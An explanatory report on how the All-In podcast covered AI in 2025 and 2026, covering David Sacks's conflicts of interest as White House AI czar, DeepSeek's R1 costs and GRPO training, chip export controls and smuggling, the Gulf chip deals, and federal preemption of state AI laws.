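# The All-In Podcast on AI in 2025, while co-host David Sacks was White House AI czar

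## Who was speaking, and did Sacks have a conflict of interest?

*All-In* is a weekly American podcast about business, technology and politics, which four technology investors launched in March 2020. Jason Calacanis, who invests in start-ups at their earliest stage, moderates. Chamath Palihapitiya founded the investment firm Social Capital, and David Friedberg runs The Production Board, a holding company in food, farming and the life sciences. The fourth host, David Sacks, was chief operating officer of PayPal and co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. From January 2025 to March 2026, Sacks was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, commonly called the White House "AI czar", and he kept appearing on the show.

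The podcast has more than a million subscribers on YouTube. Summify's *OpenAI's Code Red, Sacks vs New York Times, New Poverty Line?* (2025) lists about 534,000 YouTube views for the 6 December 2025 episode, not including audio listeners. The podcast's early audience was founders and investors. The hosts also run a yearly conference, the All-In Summit, where a ticket costs about $7,500.

The four hosts disagree about Trump. In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Basu (2026) describes Calacanis as the outlier, often critical of the president on Iran and inflation, and Palihapitiya as a prominent Trump booster. They agree more about AI, which all four regard as revolutionary. In 2025 they did clash over jobs, as Calacanis expected AI to displace many workers and Sacks thought the fear was overblown.

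The hosts talk about frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They usually call the second kind "open source". Regulatory capture means that an established company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors, and the hosts accuse AI companies that ask for regulation of doing this. They use "doomer" dismissively for anyone who warns of catastrophe or mass unemployment from AI. The hosts prefer open models and light rules, which also suit people who own stakes in start-ups, since a small company that builds on AI gains from both. The hosts' holdings are therefore worth knowing, although they don't make the arguments wrong.

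### The post

Trump announced Sacks's appointment on 5 December 2024. By then Sacks was a leading fundraiser for him among technology donors (Fortune, 2024). That June, he had hosted an event at his San Francisco home that raised about $12 million. His formal title was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and he also co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts.

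He served as a special government employee, a part-time federal official who may work up to 130 days a year and may keep private business interests within ethics rules. The status meant Sacks did not need Senate confirmation and could remain a partner at Craft, which seems to be what he wanted. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) posted, Senator Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, cited a December 2024 news report that the job had shrunk because Sacks would not leave Craft. She also quoted his post on X, in which he described spending half his time in Washington "guiding policy" and half in Silicon Valley.

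The episode of 31 January 2025, eleven days after the inauguration, is one example of how Sacks combined the two roles. He joined for the segment on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had just alarmed American investors. That subject fell within his government job, and he left after the segment while the others carried on.

In July, All-In and the Hill and Valley Forum, a network that connects technology investors with Washington, co-hosted a half-day AI summit in the capital. The four hosts moderated, senior officials spoke, Trump gave the keynote and signed executive orders on AI, and the show released the proceedings as a special episode. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*, called the summit a "surreal fusion of podcast and policy".

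### What he sold, what he kept and what the waivers allowed

Craft invests in young technology companies, so a partner there who advised on AI and crypto was bound to own assets whose value his advice could affect. Sacks and Craft sold their crypto first. By March 2025 they had sold more than $200 million of it, including at least $85 million that belonged to Sacks, according to an ethics memo that Weiss (2025) reported on. Before Sacks took the job, he and Craft had owned Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, and he had held stock in the brokerage Robinhood and the exchange Coinbase.

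Warren doubted the timing in a March 2025 letter, also on the Senate Banking Committee's site. She pointed out that the five crypto tokens in Trump's recent announcements were the five largest holdings of Bitwise, a crypto fund manager in which Craft had invested. Craft had changed its website only on 4 March to show that it had left Bitwise in January. Warren did not show that anyone had sold into the price rise, but she complained that outsiders could not tell whether anyone had.

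Sacks needed a waiver to keep some harder-to-sell stakes in private crypto companies. Federal criminal law bars an official from taking part in a government matter that would directly and predictably affect his own finances. The same statute lets the agency that appointed him waive the bar in writing if it judges the interest too small to be likely to affect the integrity of his work. On 5 March 2025, White House counsel David Warrington signed a memo, quoted by The Lever, waiving "any conflict of interest regarding particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry. In ethics law, that phrase covers rules and policies for a whole industry, not contracts, licences or lawsuits that involve named parties. Sacks could therefore help write industry-wide crypto policy, but the waiver's wording did not cover decisions about a single company he part-owned.

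Warren described Warrington's reasoning in her May letter to the Office of Government Ethics. The White House accepted that Sacks would be able to affect the value of his own investments, she wrote, but held that his private crypto stakes were not substantial because they made up less than 3.8% of his total investment assets. For a very rich man, a small percentage can still be a large sum. If his investment assets were $1 billion, 3.8% would be $38 million. Outsiders could not check the percentage because his financial disclosure form was not public. The White House said in the waiver that it had consulted the ethics office, but stressed that the decision was its own. Trump had fired that office's Senate-confirmed director about a month earlier.

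The sequence was similar for AI. Axios (2025) reported that a White House memo posted in June 2025 showed Sacks selling his holdings in the big AI developers and computing companies, including xAI and Meta. A second waiver, also from June, covered the AI interests he kept. Benzinga quoted Sacks as saying he would never have mentioned the xAI sale if reporters had not claimed "that somehow this job is making me money". *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) quotes Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics law at Washington University in St. Louis. After reading the crypto waiver, she said, "This is graft."

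### The New York Times investigation

The dispute became a national story on 30 November 2025, when the New York Times published an investigation by five reporters and accused Sacks in the headline of using his White House position to benefit himself and his friends. The reporters counted 708 technology investments in his disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. AlterNet repeated these figures in *'Tech bros out of control'*. The reporters concluded that Sacks had positioned himself to benefit personally. They also wrote that some of his AI recommendations went against national security advice and alarmed White House colleagues.

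The 449 figure counts companies and doesn't measure what the stakes are worth. "Ties to AI" is also a loose test, because by 2025 a large part of any software start-up portfolio would pass it. The number does show that Sacks's holdings were so broad that he could hardly work on AI policy without affecting something he owned, but it doesn't show that any particular decision made him money.

Others built on the Times's work but added little evidence. The consumer group Public Citizen called for Sacks to resign in *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*. The Daily Beast accused him of using public office to build the show's audience in *Trump’s Top Tech Goon Uses White House Gig to Promote His Podcast*. That charge is hard to dismiss, since few podcasts get a president as keynote speaker, as All-In did at the July summit.

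*New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role* reports that Sacks immediately called the article a "nothing burger" and said its anecdotes did not support its headline. While the reporters were still working on it, he had hired a defamation law firm, which sent the Times threatening letters. The Times stood by its reporting. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that dozens of technology executives praised him on X; Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, said he had "never seen him sharper or more necessary". This praise is weak evidence that Sacks had no conflict of interest, because it came from people whose companies stand to gain from his policies. The technology newsletter Stratechery made the more useful objection that the piece "failed on its own terms", meaning that the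 reporting did not support the headline.

The co-hosts defended Sacks in the 6 December episode of *All-In*, arguing that such coverage discourages talented people from public service, according to the summary in StationLM's *OpenAI's Code Red, Sacks vs New York Times, New Poverty Line?* (2025). Sacks had declined to speak to NPR, whose report Michigan Public ran, but he said on the show that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of positions "at a substantial cost to my net worth". He added that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among Craft's investments.

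That last claim fits badly with the March waiver, in which the White House said it had consulted the ethics office but made the decision itself. The White House also waived "any conflict of interest", which would have been pointless if there were none. Sacks may have been referring to the June document or to separate advice about the firm. But for the crypto holdings, the White House's position was that the conflict was small enough to excuse.

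The co-hosts who defended him also had interests of their own. Palihapitiya had a stake in Groq, which makes AI chips, when the show discussed who should be allowed to buy such chips, and he has told listeners about the stake. Friedberg later joined the science council that Sacks co-chairs.

### Rules, gains and listeners

Nothing in the public case against Sacks proves that he broke a rule. Clark mainly criticized the White House, which in her view had exempted him from the conflict statute. She called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and likened them to a pardon granted in advance. If she is right, the White House misused its power to waive the statute, and Sacks could still say that he acted within the permission he was given.

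The 130-day limit is more awkward. In September 2025 eight Democratic and independent lawmakers asked Sacks how many days he had worked, in a letter that Senator Warren's office (2025) published. If he had worked every weekday since the inauguration, he would have reached the limit on 25 July. The White House told reporters that it counted only the days on which he did the czar's work, and Craft said that he was splitting his weeks to stay under the cap. That is barely possible, since a year has about 260 weekdays and half of them is 130. But under the ethics office's guidance any day with more than trivial government work counts, so if he spent half his weekdays on the job, a few official calls from California on his other days each month would have put him over the limit. The lawmakers had no count of his days, so they could not show a breach.

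It is harder to say whether Sacks gained financially, partly because he and his critics measured different things. He pointed to the stakes he sold, such as the one in xAI, and to missing any later rise in their value, while his critics pointed to what he kept. Craft's portfolio still included the AI coding company Replit and the defence contractor Anduril, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), and the firm held the crypto company BitGo until 2026, after Congress had passed the stablecoin law that Sacks championed. None of this shows how much he profited, if anything, or that his advice caused any profit.

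The overlap between Sacks's investments and his advice could also be innocent. People who invest in AI start-ups tend to believe in them, and Sacks might well have given Trump the same advice without owning a share in any. Conflict-of-interest law avoids the question of motive by focusing on what an official owns. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and one of Sacks's fiercest opponents on the right, criticized him on grounds other than money. "My bigger problem is his judgment," he told NPR.

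Could listeners tell government policy from a host's opinion? Often they could not, I would guess even when they followed the news closely.

The clearest case is the plan to override state AI laws. According to Michigan Public, the White House shelved the idea the first few times Sacks pushed for it. Trump did not sign an order to that effect until December 2025, so for most of the year, when listeners heard Sacks call for a single national rule, he was lobbying his own government. His posts on X also made it hard to tell which role he was speaking in. In November 2025 he wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", and weeks later that a reversal in AI investment "would risk recession" and that the country could not afford to go backwards. The first post reads like a policy commitment and the second like an investor's worry.

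### After March 2026

Reports conflict on how Sacks's time as czar ended. In March 2026, a senior White House adviser said he would keep his AI and crypto duties while co-chairing the science council, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. The council post was not really new, since Warren had addressed him as its chair a year earlier. His term as czar ended on 26 March. Axios reported in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) that by June he was stepping back from day-to-day work and influence was passing to a wider group that included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

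Sacks kept his access to the president. Basu called him a powerful outside adviser with a direct line to Trump and gave an example from May 2026, when the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model led the White House to consider reviewing frontier models for 90 days before release. Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was far too long. Sacks has also endorsed a political operation that has more than $100 million to spend on the midterm elections in support of Trump's AI agenda.

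When Trump announced a new AI czar job in September 2026, Palihapitiya was among the people mentioned for it. The job went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). His formal task is to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that will deal with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumer and public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

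## What did the hosts say about Chinese AI and chip exports?

DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. Investors were alarmed by how little it seemed to have cost, and on 27 January their selling cut almost $600 billion from the market value of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. *All-In* covered the panic four days later, with the Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick as guest. The show notes list about 35 minutes on DeepSeek, followed by a segment on competition with China and "the Singapore backdoor" (All-In, 2025).

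Sacks said he used to put Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind American ones and now put them 3 to 6 months behind. A later measurement of DeepSeek's R1 supports his estimate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time between the release of each major open-weight model and that of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. By that method R1 was 130 days behind, a little over four months. Counting back 130 days from R1's release gives 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a similar method but gives a gap of nearly ten months for V3, which DeepSeek had released only a month before R1.

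### The $6 million model

Much of the alarm came from the belief that DeepSeek had built R1 for $6 million. Sacks objected, correctly, that the figure covered only a final training run. It comes from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) and is for V3, the general model on which DeepSeek built R1. The company calculated it using an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour (one chip running for one hour), and stated that the total left out earlier research and experiments. The cost of turning V3 into R1 became public only after the episode, when a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) put it at $294,000.

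| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3, total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Training data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1, total on top of V3 | 147,000 | $294,000 |

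The V3 number is plausible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses the model's size and standard scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

Sacks also said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth more than $1 billion. That is consistent with the $6 million figure, which covers only the rent for one training run. V3 trained on 2,048 chips. At $20,000 each, the price Sacks's numbers imply, those chips would cost about $41 million to buy, not counting staff or failed experiments. The 50,000 figure is an outside estimate of the kind that chip analyst Dylan Patel had published, and DeepSeek's papers neither confirm it nor rule it out.

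### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

Sacks thought DeepSeek had probably distilled OpenAI's models, meaning it had trained its own model on their outputs. He pointed out that DeepSeek's V3 had called itself ChatGPT in five of eight trials. OpenAI told the Financial Times that week that it had seen evidence of distillation.

The ChatGPT answers may have a more mundane explanation. Guo and colleagues write that V3's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. A model trained on enough text in which the speaker is ChatGPT may well use that name for itself. R1's later training used about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems, and for these DeepSeek sampled several answers from its own partly trained model and kept the correct ones. Most of the others came from the process that had produced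 V3's training data. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could hardly have copied all of it.

This account comes from DeepSeek, and outsiders can't inspect the data. Still, Sacks's suspicion is more plausible for V3 than for the reasoning skill that made R1 famous.

The dispute over distillation continued after both models were superseded. In October 2026, the Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) described new distillation charges from Anthropic, OpenAI and three US agencies in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, had answered that its gains came from new architecture. She Zongming adds that Moonshot improved Kimi again after the American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, which is some evidence that Chinese progress is not all copying.

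### How GRPO works

Palihapitiya was more impressed by the engineering, and praised group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used to train R1's reasoning. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts at a task are scored and the model learns to favor what scored well. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually needs a second network, about as large as the model, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO removes the second network and compares the model's answers with one another instead.

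Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem and only the first is correct. A simple program checks the final results and gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

This is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, for the correct answer and (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58, for each wrong one. Training makes the correct answer more probable and the other three less so. If three of the four had been correct, each would have scored 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so the method gives the rarer result the largest adjustment. When all four are right or all four are wrong, every answer matches the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

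GRPO also limits how much any one update can gain by changing an answer's probability, and slightly penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy. At each training step, DeepSeek used 16 answers to each of 32 questions. R1-Zero, which learned to reason this way without worked examples, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

It is unclear how much of that was due to GRPO. In a test on a smaller model, Guo and colleagues found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. GRPO mainly saves memory and effort. DeepSeek had also published the method, so American companies could use it too.

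### Would models become commodities?

Calacanis concluded from R1 that AI models would become commodities, meaning interchangeable products that compete on price. Sacks thought it was too early to say that being at the frontier would bring no reward. R1 scored slightly higher than o1 on AIME, 79.8% to 79.2%, but much lower on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, 30% to 47%.

By late 2026, both Sacks and Calacanis looked partly right. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it charged $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $10 per million of output, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Opus scored 58 and Kimi 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic could evidently still charge double for a slightly better model, as Sacks would have expected,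 but prices just below the top had converged, as Calacanis had predicted.

### The Singapore backdoor

After Sacks left the 31 January episode, Palihapitiya and Friedberg doubted that export controls work. These US rules require a licence to sell advanced AI chips to certain countries. The two discussed chips reaching China through Singapore, which accounted for close to a fifth of Nvidia's revenue.

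That revenue figure is weak evidence of smuggling. Nvidia said many customers received invoices in Singapore but had their chips sent elsewhere, and less than 2% of its sales by value shipped to Singapore. But in February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, so the suspicion had some basis.

R1 was weak evidence about smuggling either way. The chip in DeepSeek's papers is the H800, a Hopper chip that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Chinese companies could buy it legally until October 2023, so supporters of the controls could fairly say that the first rules were too loose. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He would have had little reason to say so if the controls did nothing. If chips leak through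 Singapore, that could mean either that controls are hopeless or that Washington should enforce them better, and the hosts leaned towards the first view.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf deals

The Biden administration had just tried the second. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued a week before leaving office, set chip limits for the whole world and sorted countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely.
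- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy practically none.
- Everyone else, including India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), had a national cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A country could double it by signing a security agreement with Washington.

American cloud companies that passed a security review could build beyond the national caps, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group.

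Sacks argued that the rule insulted friendly countries and slowed the spread of American technology. The Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Trump was touring the Gulf that week and announced chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #55* (2025) covers the withdrawal and the sales together.

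The sales far exceeded the old caps. Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 of its newest. The Emirati company G42 would build a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, enough to power 2.5 million chips at about 2 kilowatts each, including cooling. Reuters reported that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the two countries could import more than a million chips in total.

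As safeguards, the UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. American companies would operate most of the Abu Dhabi capacity and vet its users. Neither government published much about enforcement.

*All-In* discussed the tour twice. The summary of *Trump's Big Week*, the 17 May episode with the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro, highlights $600 billion in Saudi investment and doesn't name Sacks among the speakers. He was back a week later for *Bond crisis looming?* and spent about 18 minutes on his Middle East trip and the data-centre deals, according to All-In's published segment times. Palihapitiya also had a connection to the subject through his stake in Groq, which had won a $1.5 billion Saudi commitment in February.

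Sacks publicly defended the deals that spring on the grounds of market share. He argued that countries that could not buy American chips would buy from Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, as soon as it had enough to sell, and that their software and engineers would follow. In his view, the US would have won the AI race if most of the world ran on American chips and models. The July Action Plan turned this idea into an export programme.

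Sacks was dismissive of concerns about smuggling. He argued that Nvidia's newest chips come in racks about eight feet tall that weigh nearly two tons, so an inspector could visit a data centre and count them. One commenter at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, thought Sacks must know that real checks are harder and was simplifying for non-specialists.

Counting works against theft of whole racks, but not against a Chinese company renting time on the chips over the internet, because the racks stay in place. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University judged it unclear whether Biden's approach or Trump's was right. It called Trump's approach "almost impossible to reverse", since adversaries can more easily access hardware once it is in a foreign building.

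Critics also worried about offshoring. The Gulf states have cheap energy and plenty of capital, and if American companies train their best models there, a foreign government gains leverage over them. The Diffusion Rule's 50% and 7% limits addressed this problem, but the Gulf deals replaced them with a promise to invest in America as well. That promise adds capacity at home but doesn't limit how much companies build abroad. On this point, the critics' argument seems stronger to me.

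### Selling to China itself

The administration changed its policy on chip exports to China several times in 2025. The policy first concerned the H20, a Hopper chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the tighter rules of late 2023. The H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic per second as the H100, the standard Hopper chip, but its memory is slightly faster. Memory speed often limits how fast a model writes an answer, and reasoning models write very long answers. DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 65,536 tokens, for example. The H20 was therefore more useful for models like R1 than its arithmetic speed suggests.

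In April the government stopped Nvidia's sales of the H20 chip to China by requiring a licence, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. In July, after Huang had met Trump, the administration said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. This was odd because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and security controls don't normally have a price. On 8 December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25% share. The H200 can do six to seven times as many calculations per second as the H20.

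Sacks defended the July reversal by arguing that the H20 was an outdated chip and that a ban would leave Huawei the whole Chinese market, from which it could grow and compete abroad. Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers hooked on American technology. The argument has some merit, because most AI programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving to Huawei's takes time and money.

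Opponents, including Anthropic, answered that Chinese companies lacked computing power more than anything else. The disagreement is about whether demand or factory capacity limits Huawei's chip sales. If demand is the limit, each Nvidia sale takes a customer from Huawei. But if Huawei can sell every chip it can make anyway, each Nvidia chip adds to China's total. In 2025 the limit was mainly factory capacity. A Commerce Department official told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and Chinese companies wanted many more.

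The dependence argument also holds only if China is willing to depend on American chips. Days after the H200 decision, Sacks himself told Bloomberg that Beijing seemed to be rejecting the chip because it wanted semiconductor independence. If China intends to replace American chips, it can buy them while it is short of its own and stop when it no longer needs them.

### The gap and the smuggling in late 2026

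By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier. The research group Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Sacks's "3 to 6 months" would still be a fair description almost two years later.

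Open models do worse on other tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months when the questions are public and 8 to 10 months when they are private. It also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure deserves more weight. None of these comparisons include the models that companies have not released.

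This doesn't show whether export controls work, because nobody can observe how close China would be to the frontier without them. But it complicates Sacks's market-share test. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in December, about three months further behind than Kimi. A country that wants a model it can download and run may therefore choose a Chinese one, even if it uses Nvidia chips.

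Later evidence on smuggling went against Sacks. In May 2025, Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was his first such admission, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senator Warren called the matter a "huge national security scandal" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

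Palihapitiya's and Friedberg's views hold up better here than Sacks's. Senators pressed Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that may have passed chips on to China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang says that he did not believe Megaspeed was doing so and that Nvidia is still investigating. He also maintains that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them, and that smuggling is too complex for any company to stop alone. His account is hard to reconcile with the idea that someone need only count the racks to check for diversion.

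His testimony doesn't show that chips leaked from the Saudi or Emirati data centres. The senators also didn't learn how many chips had reached China, which *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) lists among the unanswered questions. A few thousand would make little difference to Chinese AI, while a few hundred thousand would mean that the controls had largely failed.

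## How did the show treat AI regulation, from Paris to the December executive order?

Vice President JD Vance set out the new administration's view of AI regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Britain had started the summit series in 2023 to discuss the dangers of AI, but Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead. He made four promises, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025): the United States would keep its lead in AI, resist excessive regulation, keep its models free of ideological bias and use AI to create jobs. He said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future, and that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration,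 which about 60 countries supported.

Calacanis recognised many of these ideas from the podcast. In the 15 February episode, *JD Vance’s AI Speech, Techno-Optimists vs Doomers, Tariffs, AI Court Cases*, he suggested that Sacks had helped with the speech. Sacks denied it and gave Vance all the credit. He called the shift towards opportunity "a very important corrective", because recent summits, European law and Biden's executive order on AI had all focused on risk. That was true of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, but Sacks did not mention the May 2024 summit in Seoul, where governments listed innovation and inclusion beside safety as their goals.

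The guest that week was Naval Ravikant, who co-founded the start-up investment site AngelList. He thought the leading AI companies sincerely believed in the dangers but were "motivated to believe" in them, since strict rules would keep competitors out. He also thought it was inconsistent for these companies to describe AI as too dangerous to release openly but not too dangerous for one private company to own. He said he was more afraid of the few people who would control AI than of AI itself.

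The point about motive is fair, but it applies equally to investors who want AI left alone, and it doesn't show whether the risks are real. The inconsistency is a better argument, but if it holds, it is a reason for governments to watch the leading companies more closely, which neither Vance nor the hosts wanted.

Friedberg attributed the disagreement to wealth. He argued that people in rich countries worry about losing what they have, while people in China and India see a chance to gain, so Europe will regulate and stagnate as China grows. Surveys find more optimism about AI in China than in the United States. But China also requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, which is stricter than anything in American federal law.

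Critics of the summit had a more specific complaint than the hosts acknowledged. In Seoul, 16 AI companies had promised to publish their safety policies before the Paris meeting, including the level of risk at which they would stop developing a model. Several had not done so. Paris was the obvious place to press them, but the organisers gave the subject little attention. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. An NPR host, introducing a report from Paris by Shivaram (2025), said the series of summits was becoming "less and less about safety".

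### A ten-year ban on state AI laws

By May the argument had moved from Europe to the American states. On 22 May the House voted 215 to 214 for Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. This was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state laws by writing its own rules or by simply forbidding states to act, as the moratorium did. It would have barred states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or automated decision systems, except general laws that treat AI like any other technology and laws that make AI easier to deploy.

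Senate Republicans used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes measures with no real effect on federal money. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore turned the moratorium into a funding condition, under which states seeking a share of a new $500 million fund would have to suspend their AI laws. Opponents feared that the wording also endangered money from an existing $42 billion broadband programme. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version and then backed out. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost, so the margin overstates the opposition.

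Supporters of the moratorium argued that start-ups can't follow 50 different sets of rules, and that AI sold over the internet is interstate business, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. Opponents, including 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, answered that Congress had no general AI law to replace the state ones. The opponents had the better case. Differing state laws are a good reason for a national standard, but the moratorium would have blocked those laws for ten years without setting one, and would have removed much of the pressure on Congress to do so.

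In early October, Sacks explained the defeat in the All-In episode *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*. He thought the moratorium "well intentioned" but said that too few members of either party had backed it. Republicans in particular, he said, were still angry at technology companies for censoring conservatives, above all during the pandemic. That anger was part of the reason, but Blackburn was worried about musicians and children, and the governors about their own power to legislate. They would have had those objections whichever industry the ban favoured.

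### The July summit and the Action Plan

On 23 July, three weeks after the Senate vote, Trump revived the idea of a single national rule in his speech at "Winning the AI Race", the Washington summit that *All-In* co-hosted. The other speakers included Vance, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, who runs the chip company AMD.

The hosts looked back on the day in *Trump AI Speech & Action Plan, DC Summit Recap, Hot GDP Print*. Friedberg, who had organised the event in ten days, said it was meant to counter the "negative AI narrative" that the technology would only destroy jobs. He had picked companies from data centres, chips, mining and energy to show the opposite, and had turned away several technology executives who wanted to speak. He congratulated Sacks on getting "your action plan published". Calacanis, usually the critic, praised the administration's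 speed. The hosts were badly placed to judge the policy because they had staged its launch and one of them had signed it.

Trump signed three executive orders that day:

- Federal agencies may buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.
- Agencies must speed up permits for large data centres and the power lines and plants that serve them.
- The Commerce Department must set up a programme to export American chips, models and software as complete packages.

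Sacks's favourite moment was the first order, which the White House titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". "Woke AI" is his phrase for models that lean towards progressive views on race and gender. The order applies only to what the government buys, so companies can still sell any model to other customers. But officials now have to decide what counts as neutral. In October, Friedberg objected to a California bill on hate speech because it would give officials a similar power.

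The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on the same day. R Street's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 policy goals in the 28-page document, under the headings of innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Many are what listeners would expect, such as cutting regulation, encouraging open-weight models and building power plants. The plan also advises agencies to consider a state's AI laws before giving that state AI-related money, a milder version of Cruz's idea.

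Other parts of the plan could have appeared in a Biden document. It calls for the government to test frontier models for national security risks, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. It also recommends screening customers who order synthetic DNA, and research into interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June, is responsible for the testing. LawAI, a legal research group, welcomed the sections on testing, interpretability and standards. The ideas had support in both parties. In a paper for a January 2026 hearing, the House Science Committee (2026) noted that an earlier bipartisan report had made similar recommendations on AI evaluations.

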